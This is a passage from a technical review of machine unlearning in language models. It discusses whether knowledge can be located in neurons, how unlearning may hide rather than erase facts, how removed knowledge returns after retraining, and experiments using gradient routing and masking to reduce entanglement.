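Activating a single neuron could also bring knowledge back. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron for the missing name. The model's five most likely next tokens then included a correct answer for 63% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 2% when they activated a neuron for a different name. So comparing activations can sometimes find a neuron that controls access to many facts about one person.

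Disabling one of these neurons may not be enough for unlearning. Yona and colleagues describe them as access points to facts that may be stored across many parts of the network, so disabling one could leave the facts in place. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in other model families. The names tested were all famous, whereas unlearning requests often concern people who appear rarely in the training data. Some of the neurons were also shared. Yona and colleagues list the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, and likewise for Troy and Helen of Troy.

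A neuron can control an answer without storing it. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated the gradient-attribution search for "knowledge neurons" on 20 factual prompts. The prompts asked for different facts, but on average 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The study compares such neurons to a highway sign, which directs drivers but doesn't contain the destinations. Planting data avoids this confusion because the researchers know where training wrote it, but the model may also use weights outside their mask to recall it. In LACUNA, for example, the last two layers learned to answer questions about the profiles but are outside every mask.

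Boglioni and colleagues doubt that ordinary models always store memories in a few identifiable places. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that nobody has to search for it later. *Memorization Sinks* tested a strict version of this idea, in which repeated passages could change only some feed-forward neurons and all other text could change only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly than under ordinary training. It also came to depend on the neurons reserved for memorised passages, so removing them made its predictions on new text worse.

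## What happens to located knowledge after the edit

Even if a search finds exactly the neurons that hold a phone number, an edit to them can fail in three ways. Other neurons may compensate for the change. Unlearning may leave the located neurons largely unchanged and train others to suppress the number. Or the model may start using different neurons during fine-tuning, which makes the researcher's location out of date.

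### Compensation by other neurons

When researchers silence part of a language model, later parts often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) infers from this that a model can retrieve a fact through several pathways.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating neurons don't switch on in response to the damage. They already oppose the silenced neuron in the intact model, and their opposition shrinks when its signal disappears. In four models that judged whether statements were true, one or two "core" neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's signal λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed). The contribution of a later neuron was close to a straight line:

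contribution = a + γλ.

Suppose a core neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron adds 0.5 without the core's signal (a = 0.5) but 1.5 less with it (γ = −1.5). Normally the later neuron contributes −1, so the total is 3. Removing the core's signal takes away 4 but raises the later neuron's contribution to 0.5, so the total falls by only 2.5. A researcher who scored neurons by silencing them would therefore underestimate the core neuron's contribution.

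Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those responded against the core. Ahmad and colleagues had picked units whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. The weights predicted the size of γ fairly well (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), which suggests that researchers could anticipate some compensation before an edit, though nobody has yet shown this for unlearning.

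Other neurons can also take over a removed concept during later training. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) pruned the neurons for place names from DistilBERT, a small language model, and found the concept in neurons of earlier layers after retraining. Even removing unrelated facts can partly restore a removed one. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B and then removed two other facts. The loss on the first fact fell from 8.91 to 4.85, which corresponds to a rise in probability from about 0.01% to 0.8%. The original model gave it about 95%, so the fact was still mostly forgotten.

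### Erasing knowledge and hiding it

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tested whether unlearning weakens the neurons that support an answer or strengthens others that oppose it. A neuron here is any single value computed by an attention or feed-forward matrix. Its influence on an answer is

attribution = activation × (rate at which the answer's probability changes with the activation).

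A neuron with a positive attribution supports the answer, and one with a negative attribution suppresses it. Suppose neuron P has an attribution of 0.6 for a phone number and neuron Q has an attribution of zero. Erasing the number could lower P's attribution to 0.1. Hiding it could leave P's attribution at 0.6 and lower Q's to −0.5. The attributions sum to 0.1 in both cases, but after hiding, P still supports the number, and anything that disturbs Q could bring the number back.

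Each neuron has one attribution per token of the prompt. Yang and colleagues take the highest before and after unlearning to measure the loss of positive influence, and the lowest to measure the growth of negative influence:

D⁺ = average of (highest before − highest after),

D⁻ = average of (lowest before − lowest after).

They set negative results to zero and don't count a fall below zero towards D⁺. In the example, erasing gives P a D⁺ of 0.5, and hiding gives Q a D⁻ of 0.5. They then add up the largest D⁺ values across neurons, and do the same for D⁻.

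In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the five common unlearning methods that Yang and colleagues tried, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, increased negative influence more than they reduced positive influence. The increase came from existing neurons that acquired a suppressing effect, which the researchers call "spurious unlearning neurons". After unlearning with gradient difference, these neurons appeared mainly in the query and key matrices of attention layers, which control what earlier tokens each position draws on.

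A weakness of the measurement is that an attribution depends on the answer's current probability as well as on the neuron. With two possible answers, the rate of change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 at a probability of 95% and 0.25 at 50%. If unlearning lowered the probability from 95% to 50%, the attribution of an unchanged neuron would grow about fivefold. The method counts growth in negative attributions as hiding, but not growth in positive ones. Yang and colleagues found that positive attributions also grew under gradient difference. They explain this as competition between neurons, but the change in probability could have contributed.

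### SSIUU, a penalty on new suppression

Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference. At training step t it minimises

loss = L + λ × Σ (Aᵢ(t − 1) − Aᵢ(t))²,

where L is the gradient-difference loss and Aᵢ is the attribution of weight i (the weight times the rate at which the answer's probability changes with it). The sum covers the forget examples and every weight whose attribution is currently negative. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to make suppression costly, so that training has to lower the probability by reducing positive influence.

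The penalty is described as keeping negative attributions at their original levels, but its formula compares each step only with the one before. If an attribution falls by 1 in a single step, the sum in the formula grows by 1. If it falls by 0.01 in each of 100 steps, the sum grows by only 0.01, so slow suppression still incurs little penalty.

SSIUU was tested on FaithUn, a benchmark of 664 questions about 200 celebrities, with 5% of the questions as the forget set. After unlearning, the models were retrained on either a small part of the forget set or unrelated instructions, then tested on the remaining forgotten questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Part" and "unrelated" refer to the retraining data, and "retained" is accuracy on other celebrity questions before retraining.

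| Method | Llama 3.2, retained | Llama, part | Llama, unrelated | Qwen 2.5, retained | Qwen, part | Qwen, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 58.4 | 68.4 | 16.7 | 36.2 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 | 48.1 | 33.3 | 62.1 | 27.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | 81.5 | 31.6 | 15.3 | 60.8 | 47.6 | 36.4 |
| NPO | 77.6 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 72.6 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 77.8 | 52.6 | 14.3 | 66.0 | 42.1 | 23.8 |
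| KLUE | 81.7 | 57.1 | 28.3 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 22.7 |
| SSIUU | 84.7 | 14.8 | 13.3 | 75.9 | 4.8 | 13.0 |

Before unlearning, Llama answered 91.9% of the forget questions correctly and Qwen 78.8%. SSIUU had the lowest recovery in every column and the best retention among the unlearning methods. However, the retraining tests include only questions the unlearned model got wrong, and each has three options, so a model that began to guess at random would score 33%. Compared with that baseline, Llama showed no clear recovery after unrelated retraining under any method. The forget set has only about 33 questions, so 4.8% could be a single answer out of 21.

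KLUE (a different method from CLUE) trains only the 10% of feed-forward neurons it associates with the target. In both models, retraining on part of the forget set recovered more knowledge after KLUE than after gradient difference over the whole network. On TOFU, KLUE did slightly better than gradient difference, with a word-overlap score after retraining of 43.7 against 45.4 (lower is better). SSIUU's score there was 31.8, up from 17.8 before retraining. Restricting the edit to selected neurons did not consistently protect against relearning, whereas in LACUNA the oracle's edits leaked least.

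Another measurement supports the distinction between hiding knowledge and erasing it. Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right answer and a wrong one at intermediate layers. After gradient difference, the right answer was more probable only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. A model without the knowledge should be near 50%, so the model still distinguished the right answer from the wrong one. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%.

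### Where the knowledge stays in small networks

Even before unlearning, the two-layer networks that Kodama and colleagues studied contained some neurons that detect logical rules and others that suppress false alarms. Negative influence is therefore normal in a network, and only its growth can be a sign of hiding. Gradient ascent barely changed either group's weights for the unlearned rule. Their cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.002, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle. Cosine distance doesn't measure the size of the weights, so it wouldn't detect an edit that shrank them all by the same proportion.

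When unrelated training brought a rule back, it did so mostly by reversing the edit. Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the change in the rule's weights lay along the line between the edited and the original weights. It was 98% to 99% of the change's length, whereas a random change would average about 30% to 40% for rules with four to eight variables. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved towards the original or away from it, but the return of recognition suggests they moved towards it. Entanglement made recovery more likely, with unrelated training restoring the rule in 83% of runs when the rules shared variables and 46% when they didn't.

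Kodama and colleagues also trained new networks from random weights to imitate the originals on the retained rules only. The new weights were almost at right angles to the old pattern. Unrelated training never restored the missing rule when the rules had separate variables, and restored it in only 6% of runs when the rules shared some variables. The new networks had never learned the rule, so there was no edit to reverse. For a large language model, training a replacement would take far more computation than editing a few neurons.

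### Locations that change during training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, asked whether a location found before fine-tuning still applies afterwards. The team includes CLUE's designers and again works with circuits. Its units are whole weight matrices, so the results bear on single neurons only indirectly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B on tasks such as arithmetic, searched for the circuit again throughout training, and computed

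circuit distance = sum over connections of |effect before − effect now|.

Circuits moved even when the model already answered every training example correctly. Attention matrices usually moved more than feed-forward matrices. Feed-forward matrices moved less on factual tasks, by 0.41 and 0.46 in the study's units on two sets of facts, compared with 0.74 and 0.84 on two pattern-handling skills. Some of this movement may be noise, since different samples of the same data also give somewhat different circuits.

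In the unlearning experiment, Chen and colleagues trained every matrix, only the matrices in the circuit, or an equal number chosen at random. They targeted knowledge of hazardous biology and the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, called induction.

| Matrices trained | Biology, forget accuracy | Biology, retained accuracy | Induction, forget accuracy | Induction, retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
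| All | 31.5% | 46.7% | 12.7% | 32.4% |
| Random | 28.4% | 44.1% | 4.8% | 35.9% |
| Circuit | 26.4% | 45.7% | 4.5% | 36.7% |

Choosing by circuit had an advantage of about 2 points over random choice for biology and almost none for induction. Chen and colleagues argue that localisation seems to work in unlearning because factual knowledge moves slowly, so an old location stays useful. The direction of the results fits this explanation, but the biology advantage is small and all three forget scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

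Freezing the other matrices didn't keep the mechanism in place. On biology, the feed-forward distance was 0.57 when every matrix could change, 0.74 when only the circuit's matrices could, and 0.96 when only random matrices could. A frozen matrix keeps its weights, but its importance can rise or fall as the matrices that feed into it change.

To test their explanation more directly, they let a model train freely on arithmetic, located the circuit at the end, and then restarted training with only the circuit's matrices free to change. This improved accuracy on both the target and the retained task. The result is good evidence that the timing of the search matters, but using the method in practice would require a complete training run before the real one.

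### Effects on records that nobody selected

*PrivUn* measured how unlearning some people's details affects other people's. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on contact details from Enron emails, applied 19 unlearning methods to some of the records, and tested both those records and the rest. After NPO was applied to 20% of the records, direct questions revealed about 0.5% of the details in both groups, down from 14.5%. After further training, 57% of the selected details and 58% of the others came back. A model trained without any of the private records revealed only 13% after the same amount of further training.

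The spread of forgetting followed gradient similarity, the degree to which two records would push the weights in the same direction. Gradient similarity had a correlation with forgetting of 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO. The correlation was at most 0.36 for similarity between hidden states and −0.05 for closeness in the email network.

The link with gradients follows partly from arithmetic. If gradient ascent takes a small step of size η on record i, the loss on record j changes by about η × (gᵢ · gⱼ), where g is each record's gradient. With gᵢ = (2, 1) and η = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.3 on a record with gradient (1, 1) and barely changes on one with gradient (−1, 2). The finding is still useful because researchers can use it to estimate the spread before an edit. Unlearning the 10% of records with gradients closest to the average limited later recovery to 32%, about as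 well as unlearning a random half.

All the Enron questions used the same template, which names a person and asks for one of their details. Some of the spread may come from suppressing that template, just as silencing neuron E in the worked example would affect every contact record. PrivUn's retained data were news articles, so testing on them wouldn't show whether the model had lost contact details it should keep.

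### What a comparison of activations can show

Comparing activations before and after unlearning shows where the model's processing changed. In PrivUn, NPO left the activations almost identical (a similarity above 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match) until layer 24 of 28. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) also found little change in the first two-thirds of the layers. If unlearning leaves a layer's activations exactly the same, a decoder can still read anything from them that it could before. A similarity of 0.98 is weaker evidence that the knowledge remains, because one person's phone number may account for very little of a layer's activity.

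PrivUn used the comparison to decide where to intervene. From layer 20 onwards, it pulled the activations on private records towards those of the model before fine-tuning, which reduced recovery to between 30% and 34%. Starting at layer 16 or 24 left recovery at 48% to 49%. The method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the records.

A large change in activations doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If a neuron's activation on private records falls from 2 to 0.2 while its value vector grows tenfold, its activation gap almost vanishes but its output stays the same. The weights may also have changed very little. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the key and value vectors of 2,000 neurons linked to toxic text kept nearly the same direction after unlearning, although their activations shifted more. The fall in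 shared nodes that Chen and colleagues saw after applying CLUE also doesn't establish that the knowledge was gone.

Conversely, an edit can remove knowledge from the output while the activations stay the same. Samanta and colleagues trained a small network to stop reporting one feature, with its hidden layer frozen. Its score for detecting the feature fell to 0.505, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number in the output layer raised the score to 0.815. When training could also change the hidden layer, the same repair gave a score of only 0.501, and a simple classifier applied to the hidden layer did little better than chance. More flexible classifiers could still partly detect the feature, so a classifier may miss remaining knowledge just because it is too simple.

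Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give a mathematical reason why a model can stop giving an answer but still hold the information. A language model's last step turns its hidden state into a score for each token. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, the probabilities don't change, since they depend only on the differences between scores. The hidden state can therefore carry any amount of information in that direction without affecting the output. In one of their tests, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004 when the correct answer was 2005, but a decoder trained on its layer 28 still produced 2005.

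*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) instead copies features of the forgotten class from the original image classifier into the unlearned one. If accuracy on that class rises, the paper concludes that unlearning only suppressed the features. But the copied features add information, so the rise may show only that later layers can still use it.

Both a trained decoder and a copied feature can add knowledge that the unlearned model lacks. Running the same test on a model that never saw the forget set would show how much of the result comes from the test itself. If the test recovered no more knowledge from the unlearned model than from this one, that would be evidence that the knowledge was removed from the layers tested, for the kinds of input the researchers tried.

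## Training the same model with more and less entanglement

Researchers often blame entanglement when unlearning damages knowledge the model should keep. A direct test would apply the same unlearning method, with the same data, to models that differ only in how entangled they are. Earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied the data or the method, partly because nobody had a way to control a model's entanglement. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) control it with a training technique designed for a different purpose.

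### Earlier evidence from fixed models

The main earlier study, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, by Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, varied the data. They worked with image classifiers and took each training image's embedding, the vector a classifier computes just before its last layer. Their measure of entanglement is

entanglement score = (spread of the retain set + spread of the forget set) / (average squared distance of the two sets' means from the overall mean),

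where a set's spread is the average squared distance of its embeddings from their own mean. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, the retain set is at −1 and 1, and the forget set is at 4 and 6. Both spreads are 1, the means are 0 and 5, and the overall mean is 2.5, so the score is 2 / 6.25 = 0.32. If the forget set moves to 0 and 2, the score rises to 8.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the training images by their distance from the overall mean and took three forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the list. They scored each unlearning method by how closely the resulting model's accuracy matched a retrained model's on the forget, retain and test images. They subtracted each of the three differences in accuracy from 1 and multiplied the results, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Fine-tuning here means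 further training on the retain set alone, and SalUn trains selected weights to give the forget images wrong labels.

| Entanglement score | Retrained model's accuracy on the forget set | No unlearning | Fine-tuning | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 | 95.1% | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.783 |
| 1,077 | 94.1% | 0.928 | 0.923 | 0.656 |
| 1,612 | 77.3% | 0.759 | 0.908 | 0.618 |

Every unlearning method did worst on the most entangled set, but so did the original model with no unlearning applied. The original model recognises all the forget images, so unlearning has to lower its accuracy by about 5 points on the least entangled set and 23 points on the most entangled one. The most entangled set is also the most memorised: including an image in training raised the chance of recognising it by 39 percentage points on average, compared with 8 in the least entangled set. Some of the extra difficulty may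 therefore come from memorisation, which Zhao and colleagues identify as a separate cause.

The scores don't always reflect damage to retained knowledge either. SalUn's retain accuracy rose from 91.4% with the least entangled set to almost 100% with the most entangled one. Its score fell because it forgot too much. Its accuracy on the forget images dropped to 40.7%, far below the retrained model's 77.3%. This contrasts with Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that relabelling a forget image also changes the labels of similar retain images.

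Other studies have similar limits. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) drew the retain set from Wikipedia for "low" entanglement and from the same field as the forget set for "high" entanglement. This changes what the model must keep as well as how much the two sets overlap. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) compared algorithms on a classifier that had to forget aquarium fish. Several did so but lost accuracy on related classes, while the paper's own method largely avoided this loss. The choice of algorithm therefore affected the loss, but the classifier's entanglement was the same throughout.

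*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compared facts within a model. Before unlearning, the model recalled facts better if they had more connections to other facts (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After a form of gradient ascent, the correlation became negative (−0.14 to −0.25), but it stayed positive after another unlearning method. Well-connected facts may differ from isolated ones in many other ways, such as how often they appear in the training data.

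### Confining a topic to reserved units

The technique that Wybitul and colleagues adapted comes from gradient routing, which controls where a network learns from each piece of text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replaced an activation h during training with

m × h + (1 − m) × fixed(h),

where fixed(h) has the same value as h but passes no gradient back. The result always equals h, so the model's output doesn't change, but the gradient passing back through h is multiplied by m. With m = 0, the example can't use that path to update the weights that produced h.

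Cloud and colleagues found that the effect spreads beyond the text they label. When they routed the learning signal for the word "California" to one component of a model's internal vectors, that component also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. They call this spread absorption. Units that become good at predicting a topic also help predict unlabelled text on it, which leaves less for other units to learn.

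Deleting the reserved units can still damage the rest of the model. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. Deleting the units raised the loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on biological text (by 1.69). A short period of training on web text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biological text and 0.03 above it on web text.

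*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It computes all the gradients normally, then sets those for the protected weights to zero before updating the model. In a feed-forward layer, this protects both the key kᵢ and the value vector vᵢ. The earlier version blocked the gradient at the activation mᵢ, which protected kᵢ, but the example could still change vᵢ because vᵢ comes after the activation.

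Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each transformer block (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer), they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward hidden units for biology. The training rule depends on the text:

- Biology articles, about 3.7% of the tokens, run through the whole network but update only the reserved weights.
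- For a random 10% of other text, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining 90% of other text trains every weight as usual.

After training, they permanently set the reserved weights to zero. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and one that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows what fraction of an ordinary model's training compute would reach the same loss.

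| Test articles | SGTM | Biology filtered out | Biology and related topics filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 62% | 93% | 33% |
| Culture, geography, history | 95% | 110% | 115% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general topics because they trained on other articles with the compute saved by skipping biology. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, possibly because articles on other topics also contain biology and the reserved units absorbed some of it. But it also removed much more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than filtering out biology articles did.

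The knowledge SGTM removed was slow to return when Shilov and colleagues retrained the models on a mixture of biology and other text. SGTM's model took 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's loss on biology, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU and 325 and 350 for the filtered models. SGTM's model recovered faster at first than a less-trained filtered model that was about equally good on general topics, but the two reached the ordinary model's loss at about the same time. Shilov and colleagues take the fast start as a sign that some of the removal was superficial.

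### Six models with different amounts of masking

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to vary entanglement, without deleting the reserved units. They trained six models with the same architecture, data and reserved weights as Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia model. One model had only ordinary training, and the other five used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. The researchers put the SGTM steps at the end because, if the steps had been scattered throughout training, absorption would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages.

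To check that the models differed as intended, they ran 1,024 test passages from each pair of topic groups through each model. They averaged the final layer's hidden states over each passage, scaled the result to length 1, and compared the two groups in three ways:

- Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score compares the spread within the groups with the distance between their means.
- Maximum mean discrepancy transforms the vectors so that differences in the shape of the groups also count, then measures the distance between the groups' averages.
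- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the vectors onto random lines and measures how far one group would have to move to match the other.

Biology became more separate from other topics on all three measures as the share of SGTM steps rose. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models formed a more entangled group of three (0% to 40%) and a less entangled group of three (60% to 100%).

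The models that used SGTM for the last 40% of training or less may have changed so little partly because the learning rate falls towards the end of training. If it falls to zero, the last 20% of steps account for about 2% of the learning rate summed over all steps, the last 40% for about 12%, and the last 60% for about 35%.

As a control, Wybitul and colleagues measured the separation between general topics and the fields close to biology, two groups that SGTM had treated alike. These groups also moved apart, but three to four times less than biology and general topics did. Absorption could explain this separation, because articles on medicine contain unlabelled biology.

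They then applied three unlearning methods to every model without specifying which units were reserved. Two of them, weighted gradient ascent (WGA) and RMU, also appeared in Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment. WGA combines gradient ascent on biology with training on the retain set, and RMU keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. The third, weight divergence regularisation (WDR), trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. For each method, they ran four to six settings with five random seeds each and found the smallest drop in retain performance at each level of forgetting.

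They compared the models when unlearning had raised the loss on biology by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

| Method | Retain cost, ordinary model compared with the least entangled models | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | the same two groups of models appear |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high | error ranges overlap |
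| RMU | about 4 times as high | the 20% model does as well as the less entangled group |

All three unlearning methods raised the loss on retained text less in the less entangled models. The data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the models. Zhao and colleagues' experiment could not establish this. The practical benefit varied by method. Even in the ordinary model, RMU raised the loss only about a hundredth as much as WDR did, so reducing that rise by a factor of four makes very little difference.

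WDR may have shown the weakest effect because it never uses the biology text. It disturbs all the weights and relies on the retain set to preserve useful knowledge, so it has less opportunity to use a separation between topics. Wybitul and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Medicine, chemistry and the environment are a harder test because none of the methods trained on those topics to protect them. With WGA, the ordinary model again lost about four times as much performance as the less entangled group. With WDR, the models fell in the expected order, but their error bars overlapped. With RMU, there was no clear order.

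### What else changed in the models

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, since SGTM may also affect other properties of a model. One such property is how well the model learns biology. Before Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved units, their model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The 100% model in the new experiment uses the same masking rule, so it probably also knew less biology than the ordinary model. Measuring each model from its own starting loss doesn't fully correct for this, because weakly learned material may be easier to remove.

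SGTM also concentrates what the model learns from biology articles in a few units, so localisation changed together with entanglement. The unlearning methods weren't given the locations of those units, but WGA's gradients could have directed its updates to them. A useful control would route a random 3.7% of articles, instead of the biology articles, to the reserved units. This would change the training procedure in the same way without separating biology from other topics. If biology became just as easy to unlearn, entanglement would not be the explanation.

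The error ranges cover variation between five unlearning seeds but not between training runs, because there is only one trained model at each level of SGTM. Lanyon and colleagues found that the results of some unlearning methods vary widely between copies of an image classifier trained from different starting points. The agreement between three models on each side makes chance a less likely explanation for the WGA result, but it does little to rule out chance for WDR's small difference.

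It is also unclear how thoroughly the models were trained. The published settings list 9,689 steps with 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each. If 16 is the total per step, the models were trained on about 159 million tokens, roughly 4% of the 3.7 billion in the Wikipedia data. But 16 may be the number per processor, and Shilov and colleagues used 512 passages per step. Even fully trained, the models would be tiny by current standards, and biology is a much broader target than one person's records.

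The experiment measured entanglement in the final layer, which is its main limit for a search that compares neurons. Two topics can be far apart there and still depend on many of the same hidden units in earlier layers. SGTM even encourages some sharing, because biology articles run through the whole network and can use anything it has learned from other text, although they can't change the unreserved weights. The reserved units also learn from 90% of the other text. Nobody has counted the shared neurons in these six models, so the experiment doesn't show whether their number fell or whether activation gaps became more reliable.

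Still, the result adds to Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which giving a method the location of the planted knowledge didn't improve the model's outputs. Here the methods had no such information, yet they worked better on models in which the topics were further apart. Side effects may depend more on how a model organises its knowledge than on how accurately researchers can find it afterwards.

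### Confining knowledge in advance or finding it later

If developers confine a topic to certain weights during training, they know which weights to delete and don't need to search for them. Similarly, Boglioni and colleagues knew where LACUNA's profiles were because they had masked the training updates. Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models may relearn a concept quickly because it is hard to identify the right part of a network after training.

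The drawback is that developers must decide before training what they might want to remove, and label it. Absorption makes gaps in the labels matter less. When training a small model on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. After they deleted the reserved units, however, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on English and 965,000 Spanish tokens.

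In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in a model with 800 million parameters. They added a separate module for each of four specialised subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and labelled only half of the training data. With the modules for the unwanted subjects switched off, the model's loss on those subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on data filtered with the same labels matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through. When all the data was labelled, filtering and LoRA adapters worked about as well as the modules, so the modules' advantage in removing knowledge depends on some labels being missing.

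The modules still gave results close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model at each size from 2 billion upwards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to models with 32 billion parameters, but it trains adapters on top of a frozen model. Training this way can confine what the model newly learns, but not what it already knew.

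A model that can switch a subject on for trusted users also has to learn that subject well. Shilov and colleagues reserved more units for biology and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. This raised the model's knowledge of biology before deletion from the equivalent of 15% of ordinary training compute to 70%, but it also raised the knowledge left after deletion from 1% to 12%.

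Topic labels don't help with most privacy requests, because developers can't predict who will ask. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) labels each text by its source instead. In its 1-billion-parameter model, about 6 million Wikipedia articles are treated as separate sources. Each feed-forward layer has 500 hidden units that are always active and 8,000 others, 100 of which are randomly assigned to each article. Details found in only one article tend to collect in its 100 units, because text from other articles rarely overwrites them there. Information that appears in many articles collects in the 500 shared units.

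To forget an article, the model stops using that article's combination of units. In tests, it lost facts found only in that article but kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed those in the target article.

As with Neuron Adjust, anyone who has the model can reverse this. Ghosal and colleagues say that developers can instead delete an article's units permanently. But each article uses 100 of the 8,000 units, so about 75,000 articles share each unit. Deleting one article's units would remove an average of only 1.25 of any other article's 100 units, but after about 55 such deletions, half of all the units would be gone.

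The method also depends on labelling sources consistently. *Memorization Sinks*, the earlier work it builds on, gave each repeated passage its own combination of units, and reports that isolation worked less well when half of the repetitions had the wrong identifier. Similarly, if a phone number were copied across several websites, the model would learn it as shared knowledge, and switching off one website's units would not remove it. The method is therefore better suited to withdrawing a document than to removing all information about a person.

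Searching after training requires no such preparation. It works on existing models and can be used for requests that nobody foresaw, but it is limited by whatever entanglement ordinary training produced. Neither approach can fully separate abilities that depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the ability to build one may necessarily harm the model's general ability in biology. They expect gradient routing to make this trade-off less severe but not to eliminate it.
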